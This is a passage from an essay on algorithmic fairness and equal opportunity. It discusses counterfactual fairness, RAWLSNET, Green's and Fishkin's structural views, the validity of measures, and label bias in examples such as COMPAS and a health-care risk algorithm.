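Both sides describe the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would have received in group a′, after changing everything that group membership affects, such as her schooling and test scores. The condition assumes that race or sex can be a cause, which some researchers dispute.

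Applying it requires a causal model, which gives an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. Some of these causes are background factors, U, that group membership does not affect. The simplest model for the admissions example is that a score equals the group's average plus U. For an applicant from the second group with a score of 1,076, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer U from her record: 1,076 − 950 = 126.
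2. Change her group from the second to the first.
3. Recalculate her score: 1,100 + 126 = 1,226.

On this model, a counterfactually fair college must treat a score of 1,076 from the second group the same as a score of 1,226 from the first. It can do this by admitting the top fifth of each group.

Leaving out the protected attribute may not make decisions counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. If it uses both car colour and race, it can separate a taste for red from aggressive driving. In a linear model, the resulting prices are counterfactually fair.

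### The law school test

Kusner and colleagues tested their idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance test scores and college grades, and described three ways to make the predictions fair, each with stronger assumptions than the last. The first uses only recorded facts that race and sex do not affect, but this survey had none. The second assumes that a hidden trait, called knowledge, affects all of a student's results and does not depend on race or sex. The third predicts each student's earlier results from race and sex alone, and treats the difference between actual and predicted results as the part that race and sex did not cause.

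| Predictor | Typical error in predicting first-year grades |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Test scores and college grades only | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences left over after accounting for race and sex | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the most accurate one. This may not be a real loss, because Kusner and colleagues thought the first-year grades might themselves be biased.

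The test does not show that the predictors were fair, because their fairness depends on the causal model being right. The second method assumes that students of every race have the same average knowledge. If poor schools have left some groups knowing less, the method still treats the whole gap in scores as bias. A supporter of the third view might welcome that correction, but the estimate would then measure what students could have known rather than what they know.

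*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) reports a later method that roughly halved the measured effect of the protected attribute on predictions from the law school data, with almost no increase in error. That method also needs a causal model, and several such models can fit the same data.

### What the data cannot show

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this matters because we never observe the same person in both groups, so we can't tell how her two scores would be related. The simple model above assumes they are perfectly correlated, so that someone 126 points above average in one group would also be 126 points above average in the other.

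Suppose the correlation is only 0.5. If the applicant with 1,076 had been in the first group, her score could have fallen anywhere in a wide range, averaging 1,163. She would have had about a 31% chance of reaching the cut-off of 1,226. Since the college admits her in her actual group, admitting the top fifth of each group is no longer counterfactually fair. Yet both models predict the same distribution of scores in each group, and no experiment could tell them apart. Kusner and colleagues describe such assumptions as generally "unfalsifiable".

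Even the meaning of the question is open to dispute. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different kind of counterfactual to the law school data and finds that this can change which model to use.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness is little more than equal selection rates. They are partly right. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a simple model of graduate admissions with no hidden common causes. But Silva shows that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Admitting the top fifth of each group always gives equal rates, whatever the correlation between a person's two scores.

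Rosenblatt and Witter's practical advice still holds after this correction. They recommend preserving the order of individuals within each group. Two simple algorithms that do this outperformed three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several data sets. A college that ranks applicants within groups can defend that policy openly, without claiming to know how each applicant's life would have gone.

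### Which effects of group membership to remove

The Berkeley case shows why someone might find the basic condition too strict. Women had a lower overall admission rate largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If the choice of department is legitimate, perhaps its effect on admission should stand. *Path-specific* versions of counterfactual fairness allow group membership to affect decisions through some causes but not others, though someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable. For example, a college might accept the effect of race on academic preparation but try to remove its effect on access to test coaching.

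Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious problem in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that causal fairness conditions almost always lead to policies that anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would consider worse than an alternative. In their model of college admissions, a different policy would produce more graduates and a more diverse class. A supporter of the third view could accept fewer graduates for the sake of fairness, but would find it harder to accept less diversity as well.

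One prominent definition can even require the college to give all applicants the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. If an applicant could have had almost any score had she belonged to the other group, her chance of admission must equal the average chance across all those possible scores. Only a rule that gives everyone the same chance can satisfy this for every applicant.

### The internship case

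In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test whether counterfactual fairness matches any egalitarian ideal. They imagine an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish. All the students had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but only some did. Many Hispanic students speak Spanish at home and are fluent without the class. The employer uses a Spanish exam to choose among applicants.

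Ethnicity affects the exam scores, so the selection is not counterfactually fair. Some Hispanic students who passed would have failed if they had not been Hispanic. But every student had a sufficient opportunity to learn Spanish, which is all that one version of substantive equal opportunity requires. An employer can therefore be fair without satisfying counterfactual fairness.

The case is less persuasive under more demanding ideals of equal opportunity. On Arneson's reading of Rawls, people with the same talent and willingness should have the same prospects. But among students who did not want to study Spanish, only those who grew up speaking it qualify. Luck egalitarians can say that the others chose not to take the class, but some Hispanic students made the same choice and still qualify. Counterfactual fairness may therefore be closer to these ideals than the case suggests.

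Castro and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies the condition but is unfair. In their example, a law school admits applicants who took a pre-law course. A lottery had assigned the students to two racially integrated high schools, only one of which offered the course. Race did not affect who could take it, but students at the other school never had the chance. One could add the school to the list of protected attributes, but every other kind of bad luck would then need the same treatment.

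Castro and colleagues conclude that none of the measures they examined tracks any of the ideals in every situation. Their longer paper, *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023), treats "fairness" as a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns.

### RAWLSNET

*RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that calculates which admission rates would give equally talented people the same chance of a good job later.

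It uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. In the main example, talent and family status affect test scores, scores and status affect college admission, and college and status affect who gets a good job. The user specifies that talent justifies unequal outcomes, that status does not, and that the college controls only its admissions table. The goal is a version of Rawls's principle:

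P(job | talent, status) = P(job | talent)

RAWLSNET changes only the admissions table. Let c(e, s) be the chance of admission for someone with test result e and status s. The chance of a good job for someone with talent t is then:

P(job | t, s) = Σ P(e | t, s) × [c(e, s) × P(job | college, s) + (1 − c(e, s)) × P(job | no college, s)]

The sum runs over all test results. The admission chances are the only unknowns, and each is multiplied only by known numbers, so the equations are linear and a computer can solve them easily.

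Some invented numbers show how large the correction can be:

| | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good job with college, and without | 70% and 30% | 60% and 20% |
| Chance of a high test score if talented, and if less talented | 90% and 40% | 70% and 20% |
| Admission rate for high scorers, and for low scorers | 60% and 20% | 93% and 53% |

If the college keeps its rates for high-status applicants, it must use the low-status rates in the last row. Talented people then have a 52% chance of a good job and less talented people a 44% chance, whatever their status.

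Part of this correction makes up for employers' preference for high-status graduates over others from the same college. Liu and colleagues apply their method only to decisions before hiring, so that employers can still choose the best-qualified candidates. In this example, though, employers continue to favour high-status graduates, and the college only offsets the effect.

### How RAWLSNET performed

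Liu and colleagues tested the system on four cases. In the college example, it equalised the chances of a good job, but it could only reduce the gap when they capped admissions at 50% of applicants. The table gives one comparison from each of the other three cases.

| Case and outcome | People compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus recruitment in India: a high salary | Men and women with high school-test scores | 62% and 34% | 48% and 48% |
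| Synthetic company data from IBM: a promotion | Men and women with doctorates | 40% and 37% | 35% and 35% |
| Invented election: winning office | Good leaders from political and other families | 74% and 42% | 68% and 63% |

These results are calculations from the altered networks, and nobody tried the policies on real people. The election case had no exact solution, because seven of the eight probabilities of receiving campaign funds would have had to exceed 100%. In the company case, the system equalised the promotion chances of men and women with doctorates by lowering both, which the condition permits because it requires only equal chances.

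The largest difficulty is measuring talent. Liu and colleagues used education as a proxy in the company data and early test scores in the Indian data. They acknowledge that home life affects such scores, so the proxy may reintroduce the bias they want to remove. They suggest that experts build several plausible networks and look for a policy that works well in all of them. RAWLSNET can also generate artificial data from an imagined fair society, which researchers could use to check whether an algorithm introduces unfairness of its own.

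### Milder corrections

Decision-makers can make smaller corrections without a causal model, for example by changing the outcome they predict. *Relative notions of fairness* notes that students from less privileged backgrounds may get lower college grades than their classmates but do equally well in the labour market. A model that predicts career success might therefore show a smaller gap between groups than one that predicts grades.

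Another option is to look for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps in selection or error rates. The chapter reports that such models exist in many cases, including some high-stakes ones. Its claim that all these corrections violate the narrow view seems too strong for two equally accurate models with a common cut-off, because the narrow view gives no reason to prefer the one with larger gaps. Neither option can remove a gap that comes from real differences in preparation.

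### Whether the correction sets people up to fail

Critics worry that a college does not help people by admitting them to courses they are not ready for. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, students who enter with a score of 1,076 will on average do worse than those who enter with 1,226.

But we should compare these students' outcomes with what would otherwise have happened to them. Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish an applicant's chance of graduating if the college admits her from her chance if it rejects her, since she may graduate from another college. Suppose she has a 60% chance of graduating from a selective college, where her classmates average 80%, and a 50% chance elsewhere. She will probably do worse than her classmates, but she is better off there than elsewhere. The objection succeeds only when admission lowers her own chance of graduating.

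Colleges can also raise those chances. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests summer classes, introductory courses that assume less background knowledge, and scholarships so that poorer students don't have to work. Such support is a good reason to prefer the Rawlsian procedure, which includes it, to one that ends with selection. RAWLSNET's main example leaves out the problem of unequal preparation, because graduates' job prospects in the example do not depend on how well prepared they were when they entered college.

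The objection is stronger in lending. A borrower who cannot repay may be left with both the debt and a damaged credit record, and a lender has few ways to raise her income.

### Where the correction should stop

The other main objection is that the third view doesn't make clear how much to correct for past disadvantage. The college in the admissions example could add anything from 0 to 150 points to the second group's scores. If it compensated for half the gap, it would add 75 points and admit about 12% of the group at a cut-off of 1,200. But the college can't determine from the test scores alone whether to add 50, 75 or 150 points.

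One possible limit is to correct only for deficits that the decision-maker can help repair. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that it is more reasonable for employers to discount missing qualifications that they could teach on the job. This limit would explain why the third view is plausible for colleges and first jobs but not for large loans. It does not fit health insurance. According to the chapter, we may want insurers to ignore the cost of existing illnesses even though insurers cannot cure them, so different goods probably need different limits.

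The lack of a single limit is not a good reason to reject all correction, since formal equal opportunity also leaves people to decide what counts as a qualification. Without such a limit, an evaluator can still check whether a college applied the correction it announced, but she cannot derive the right size from the doctrine.

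## Fourth view: equal opportunity belongs to institutions and whole lives

A college cannot tell from test scores how far to correct for past disadvantage. Supporters of the fourth view think this difficulty arises because people expect too much of a single admissions rule. An applicant's prospects also depend on her schools, the law, the job market and all the other decisions she will face. Supporters therefore see equal opportunity as a feature of these arrangements taken together, not of any one decision rule.

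### Rawls and the basic structure

Rawls applied his principles of justice to what he called the *basic structure* of society. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes this structure as the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which determine people's rights, duties and prospects. Rawls warned in *A Theory of Justice* that principles suited to the basic structure may not suit private associations.

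Fair equality of opportunity is therefore a standard for a society, not for a lender or an employer. Their duty is to obey just laws, including laws that require open competition. An engineer who says that a hiring model satisfies Rawls's principle has misunderstood what the principle applies to. This objection goes further than Khan and colleagues' objection that equalised odds tests only single decisions, because even testing every decision a company ever made would not show that the principle was satisfied.

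It is hard to say where the basic structure ends. One small lender is not part of it, but a credit score that nearly every lender uses may affect people's prospects as much as a tax law does. The handbook chapter holds that AI systems help shape the basic structure when they control access to things like jobs and welfare benefits. If so, Rawls's restriction may exempt a single firm's model but not a scoring system that a whole industry relies on.

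### Green on the impossibility of fairness

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* criticises methods that examine one decision point in isolation. The "impossibility" in the title is the mathematical result that no score can satisfy both equalised odds and calibration within groups if the groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect. The earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, which met equalised odds but not calibration, was a case of this.

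Green traces the dilemma to two things outside the decision. Before it, social conditions give the groups different base rates. After it, the institution punishes the people it judges unfavourably or refuses them something valuable. Anyone who studies only the decision takes both as fixed and can only choose between criteria. Green proposes changing both. The *relational response*, which draws on Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, reduces the gap between groups. The *structural response*, which draws on Joseph Fishkin, reduces what people lose from an unfavourable decision.

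If the relational response fully succeeded, the conflict would disappear. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each group would succeed, and the lender still selects 80% of them and 20% of the others. It then selects 50 people from each group, of whom 40 succeed, and all five fairness conditions hold.

More accurate prediction would not achieve the same thing. Green imagines a model that perfectly predicts which defendants will reoffend before trial. It would satisfy equalised odds and calibration. But past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so courts that followed the model would jail Black defendants at a higher rate. Bernard Williams's warrior contest had the same flaw, even though its selectors correctly judged who was strong.

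### Pretrial detention in three steps

Green calls the alternative *substantive algorithmic fairness* and applies it to American courts that use COMPAS and similar models to help decide whom to detain before trial.

The first step is to ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. Green answers yes to both questions. Detention takes away defendants' freedom, makes conviction more likely and harms their later employment. If both answers were no, Green would accept the usual statistical methods.

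The second step is to look for reforms. On the relational side, Green cites research that links better access to education, welfare and affordable housing with lower crime. On the structural side, courts could detain fewer people, regardless of their risk. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Courts could also give high-risk defendants practical support.

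Green waits until the third step to ask whether algorithms can help. Some states use them to clear criminal records faster, and a court could use risk scores to decide whom to support. Green expects many other algorithms to prove unnecessary or harmful.

The method is a less complete escape than the paper's title suggests. If a court used risk scores to allocate limited places in a support programme, it would still have to choose between equalised odds and calibration as long as base rates differed. Its mistakes would do less harm, though, because getting help one doesn't need is much better than spending an unnecessary month in jail. The relational response would remove the conflict by closing the gap in base rates, but that could take generations, and courts have to decide cases in the meantime.

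Doctrines of equal opportunity fit pretrial detention badly, so Green's discussion of college admissions is more relevant to them. In admissions, the relational response is to give Black and White children more equal schooling. The structural response is to create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that rejection matters less.

### What comparisons between groups leave out

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that researchers came to treat comparison between groups as the main question of justice. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who had no new arrest within two years, the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the reporters had found no gap. People could still object to jailing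 anyone for a crime they might commit, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant.

Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the applicant's video. A tool that chose applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, since everyone would have the same chance, but it would still violate formal equal opportunity.

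Audits of single tools can also miss unequal treatment. Narayanan observes that employers use automated interviews mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres, and rarely to hire software engineers. An audit that compares only the people who took one test cannot detect this difference.

A model's error rates also cannot show how people will use it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within a given county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Narayanan therefore wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff and rules.

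Equal opportunity is a comparative ideal, so a measure of it need not detect every unjust detention, and that part of the argument does not count against such measures. The hiring and Kentucky examples are more damaging because in them the usual tests fail to detect the unequal or irrelevant treatment they are meant to detect.

### Bottlenecks

Fishkin's 2014 book *Bottlenecks* provides a theory for the fourth view. *‘Bottlenecks’ Exposes Obstacles* (2014), Texas Law's interview with Fishkin, describes bottlenecks as narrow places through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. Fishkin named class as the bottleneck that most needs scrutiny.

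Brookings' *Bottlenecks*, from a series of essays on the book, holds that equal opportunity "cannot actually be achieved". The first reason it gives is that families differ in what they can give their children. Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism* suggests another aim. If one test at eighteen decides everyone's career, we should ask whether the test is fair and also why so much depends on it. Community colleges loosen such a bottleneck by giving people another route.

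*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) uses the warrior society to show what this adds. If the state raised every child from birth in an academy for warriors, development would be equal, but a child with a gift for scholarship or craft would still have no way to succeed. The equation for Rawls's principle would not reveal the problem, because it compares only people with the same talent for fighting.

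A bottleneck's *severity* combines its pervasiveness (the range of people and opportunities it affects) and its strictness (whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference). Its *legitimacy* is how well it can be justified. *Opportunity bottlenecks* (Cojocaru, 2025) gives the example of a high credit score, which is a legitimate requirement for a business loan but an arbitrary one for a job. Jain and colleagues argue that severe bottlenecks need attention even when they are legitimate.

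### Many employers with one tool

Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. This could shut the same applicants out of many jobs. Suppose ten employers each consider the same 1,000 applicants and interview half of them. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant will get no interviews. If they share a tool and a cut-off, they will all reject the same 500 people. Each employer could have the same selection rates and error rates for every group in both cases, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference.

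Kathleen Creel, a co-author of *Algorithmic Pluralism*, had earlier examined such exclusion with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They argue that a single employer does not wrong applicants merely by using an arbitrary criterion, because applicants have no general right that a firm pursue its own aims efficiently. Defenders of formal equal opportunity would disagree. But Creel and Hellman think that when the same criterion shuts a person out of much of the job market, the exclusion needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion does not provide. Even a criterion that helps employers may not justify so much harm. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

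Having many employers or many models does not guarantee people several chances, since ten different models may reject the same people, and it may not even be necessary. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which one algorithm controls all opportunities but rewards 99% of people each year and excludes a different 1% each time. Almost everyone there has repeated chances to live well. Jain and colleagues conclude that the only essential kind of pluralism is for many different people to have several chances at things they value. Variety in models, criteria and decision-makers is useful only if it brings this about.

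### Measuring severity

Jain and colleagues suggest that regulators could begin to measure severity by checking how similar different models' predictions are. A simple version would divide the share of people whom every employer rejects by the share we would expect if employers decided independently:

H = P(every employer rejects) / [P(first rejects) × P(second rejects) × …]

With ten independent employers, H is 1. With the shared tool, it is 0.5 divided by 1/1,024, or 512. No single employer can calculate H, because it does not know whom its competitors reject. Jain and colleagues want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to collect this information. The commission might find, for instance, that every firm's software rejects people who left work to care for children.

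H would be misleading by itself. It could be enormous in the society with one algorithm, although only 1% of people lose out in any year. It would also be high for surgeons' jobs, because every hospital rejects people without medical training. Besides H, a regulator would need to know how many people are excluded and for how long, and to judge whether the criterion was legitimate.

Cojocaru, an economist at the World Bank, measured the need for personal connections, a bottleneck unrelated to algorithms. In a 2010 survey across Europe and Central Asia, 56% of adults said connections were very important or essential for getting a good government job, a good private-sector job or a university place. About 40% had no such connections. Among workers without connections, those who thought them vital for a good private-sector job were 5.5 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their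 own job.

Cojocaru also compared the results with a measure of unequal opportunity based on Roemer's types and found a correlation of only 0.33 across 16 countries. Sweden and Croatia had similar scores on the Roemer measure, but far more people in Croatia thought connections were vital. The two measures probably capture different things, although the survey recorded what people believed about connections, not how employers hired.

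Measures like these operationalise part of Fishkin's theory, but at the level of a job market or a country. An engineer cannot build one hiring model to meet a limit on severity, because the result depends on what other employers do. A regulator could check and enforce the limit. Neither measure shows whether a society offers enough different kinds of good life, which is also part of the theory.

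### Standing and respect

Relational egalitarians such as Anderson think equality is mainly about how people treat each other. The political theorist Iris Marion Young applied this idea to opportunity. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* reports Young's argument that rights, opportunities and power depend on social processes, so we cannot fully describe them as goods that people hold in larger or smaller amounts. The chapter also cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who finds that most fairness metrics rest on the opposite assumption, since they compare groups' shares of goods such as jobs or accurate predictions.

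The chapter's examples include Dutch risk-scoring algorithms for childcare benefits, which treated ethnic minorities and poor people as more likely to commit fraud. A family that kept its benefits could still object to the suspicion. Similarly, a transgender traveller screened by an airport body scanner that allows for only two genders may board her plane but still not be treated as an equal.

Counting respect as another good and equalising it would not guarantee that anyone gains respect. If a company makes some applicants go through a demeaning automated interview, it could achieve equality by making everyone do so. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes a judge who treats every group alike but wrongs them all by denying parole to everyone, regardless of the facts of their cases.

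The objection succeeds against criteria that compare rates, but respect can still be checked. An auditor can find out whether rejected applicants receive reasons, can correct mistakes in their records and can appeal to a person. These are conditions on a procedure, and a lender or employer can meet them on its own.

### Institutions consist of decisions

A defender of decision rules can reply that institutions act through decisions like these. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the textbook by Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, makes this point with a study of Uber. Female drivers earned 7% less per active hour than male drivers, although the algorithm that assigned trips did not use gender. Differences in where drivers worked, their experience and their driving speed explained the gap.

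The chapter adds that some of these differences may come from discrimination. Women were much more likely to stop driving for Uber, perhaps because passengers harassed them, and so gained less experience. Uber's system turned a wider inequality between men and women, which Uber did not create, into lower pay for women. Uber could respond by making harassment easier to report and acting more firmly on reports.

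Hiring is a simpler case. One study found that when mostly White firms recruited through their employees' contacts, the chance of a Black hire was nearly 75% lower than when they used newspaper advertisements. A firm can advertise its jobs without waiting for government reform.

These examples show that firms cannot leave all responsibility for equal opportunity to the state. They give less support to the statistical criteria, because none of the remedies involves adjusting a model's thresholds.

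### Guidance for an unjust society

Lenders must also decide on today's applications before anyone has reformed the schools. Fazelpour and Lipton explain why *ideal theory* offers lenders little help with this. Philosophers who use this approach describe a perfectly just society and judge real ones by how far they fall short of it. They often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so their theories don't cover what a lender should do when governments and employers have failed in their duties. Rawls's restriction to the basic structure is less convincing where that structure is unjust, because a lender can hardly rely on it to secure equal opportunity.

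In *non-ideal theory*, philosophers start from actual injustices and ask what causes them, what would reduce them and who should act. They treat ideals as hypotheses about what might help, to be revised if they do not work.

This approach also counts against the first view, because Fazelpour and Lipton regard most fairness criteria as small-scale ideal theory. Demographic parity, for example, describes a pattern we might expect in a just society. A lender that forces its figures to fit the pattern may leave the causes of inequality in place, or make things worse. They compare this with race-blind policy, which could block remedies for past discrimination now, even if a just society would ignore race.

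Green's method partly meets the demand for guidance. Each reform is useful on its own, so work can begin before society is just. But Green admits that the method gives no precise plan and that people will disagree about which hierarchies count. The method also offers little guidance to a loan officer who must choose between two applicants.

### Criteria as diagnostics

People can also use statistical criteria without treating them as proof of fairness. Narayanan and his co-authors called them "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and said nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Hardt and colleagues said much the same about their own test in 2016. Narayanan also credits the field with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

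If the criteria are diagnostics, the first and fourth views conflict less than they seem to, but they still recommend different responses to a bad result. Suppose a lender finds that, among applicants who would repay, it approves a smaller share of one group than of another. Hardt and colleagues' method would change the cut-offs. On the fourth view, the lender should first find out why the rates differ, and a regulator should find out how many other lenders are refusing the same people.

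## Whether merit can be read from the data

Doctrines of equal opportunity compare people by qualification, talent or effort, which nobody can observe directly. A model has only a label to stand in for these, such as repayment, a college grade or a manager's rating. A lender that compares true positive rates between groups, for example, relies on its record of who repaid. If that record is a poor guide to merit, the lender can meet every fairness condition based on it and still treat equally qualified people differently.

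### Checking a measure against the idea behind it

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two standards from the social sciences for judging such measures. *Construct reliability* means a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. *Construct validity* means it captures the intended concept. They give the example of software that many American school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His skill can hardly have changed that much, so the measure is unreliable.

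Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | A teacher's score should not jump from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | Income misses the wealth and education that are part of socioeconomic status |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with measures already known to be good | One teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
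| Discriminant | Whether it varies with things it should not | A measure of socioeconomic status should not match gender perfectly |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that played no part in building it | Taller people should usually weigh more |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports well-founded claims about the concept | People of higher status should tend to be healthier |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Teachers start to "teach to the test" |

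Engineers usually judge a model by how well it predicts the labels of new cases, which doesn't test whether the labels measure merit. Comparing several models may not help either. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of other tools that predict arrests, but all these tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

A label can measure the wrong thing, reflect the bias of the people who recorded it, or be missing for everyone the institution refused. Each of these faults affects true positive parity differently.

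### A label that stands for the wrong thing

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes allocate places by need, not merit, but the measurement problem is the same. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients' risk scores with their health and medical costs in the year the scores were meant to predict.

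Without using race, the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs, on the assumption that the patients who would cost the most needed the most care. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was roughly calibrated within groups as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care even with insurance, and that distrust or doctors' attitudes may also have contributed.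 Because of this difference in spending, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. A second experiment, which trained models in the same way on different labels, is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked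 patients at random from those with similar scores.

True positive parity does not protect against this fault. Suppose there are 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 in each need the programme. All 40 in the first group have high costs, but only 20 in the second do, because the other 20 cannot easily see a doctor. A model that perfectly predicts high costs selects 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups when measured against cost, but only 50% in the second group when measured against need.

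Collecting more information about each person can make the error worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider a model trained to predict arrests as a proxy for criminal behaviour. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so people there build up longer criminal records for the same behaviour. Adding a defendant's neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can make its predictions of behaviour less accurate. An engineer who tested the model only against arrest data would not detect that loss of accuracy.

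### A label recorded with bias

Sometimes the label is the right measure of merit, but people record it unfairly. For example, a manager may rate some women's good work as poor. The effect on true positive parity depends on whose work the manager misjudges.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100, the second group has 20 members who would succeed. The selection rule picks 16 of them, a true positive rate of 80%. Suppose the records wrongly show half of the 20 as failures.

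| Which ten successes the records show as failures | Recorded successes | Selected among them | Apparent true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half: eight selected, two rejected | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All four who were rejected, and six who were selected | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Ten who were selected | 10 | 6 | 60% |

If the mistakes are random, the remaining successes are a fair sample of all successes, so the true positive rate does not change. Equalised odds is less robust because it also compares false positive rates. The eight selected people wrongly recorded as failures now count as mistaken selections, which raises the measured false positive rate from 20% to 27%.

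Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that requiring true positive parity can correct for bias in the training data. For example, 90 promising applicants from a disadvantaged group might include 60 who would succeed. If the records show half of those 60 as failures, the model learns from 30 successes and 60 failures, and it makes the fewest apparent mistakes by rejecting all such applicants. True positive parity rules this out, because the model would then also have to reject the good applicants in the other group. Under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, the most accurate model on the biased data that satisfies true positive parity is also the most accurate model on the true data. Demographic parity and equalised odds succeed in fewer circumstances.

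This argument gives even an employer who cares only about accuracy a good reason to adopt the criterion, but it relies on strong assumptions. Successes must be equally common in both groups, the mistakes in the records must be random among people who would succeed, the labels must not be too noisy, and the advantaged group must be large enough. The biased data cannot show whether the first two hold. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that imposing parity without allowing for label errors can increase inequality. It adds that "correcting" accurate labels could do the same.

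The pattern of errors in arrest records can matter a great deal. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how offences that did not lead to an arrest could change the findings about COMPAS. COMPAS had given a low-risk rating to 48% of White defendants who were arrested again, a higher share than among rearrested Black defendants.

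Suppose that another 12 in every 100 White defendants reoffended without being caught, so that White and Black defendants reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that, for most ways of distributing the hidden offences, the gaps in error rates would grow even though the reoffending rates were equal. If the people who escaped arrest mostly had low scores, COMPAS underestimated the risk of even more White reoffenders than the records showed. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the records for Black defendants are complete and that nobody was arrested falsely. The researchers call these assumptions implausible but show that the method works without them.

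### A label missing for people who were refused

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Because of this *selective labels* problem, it cannot observe its true positive rate. If it counts only borrowers with a known outcome, it has approved 100% of those who repaid, in every group and under any approval rule. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes this result in a proof that equality among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants.

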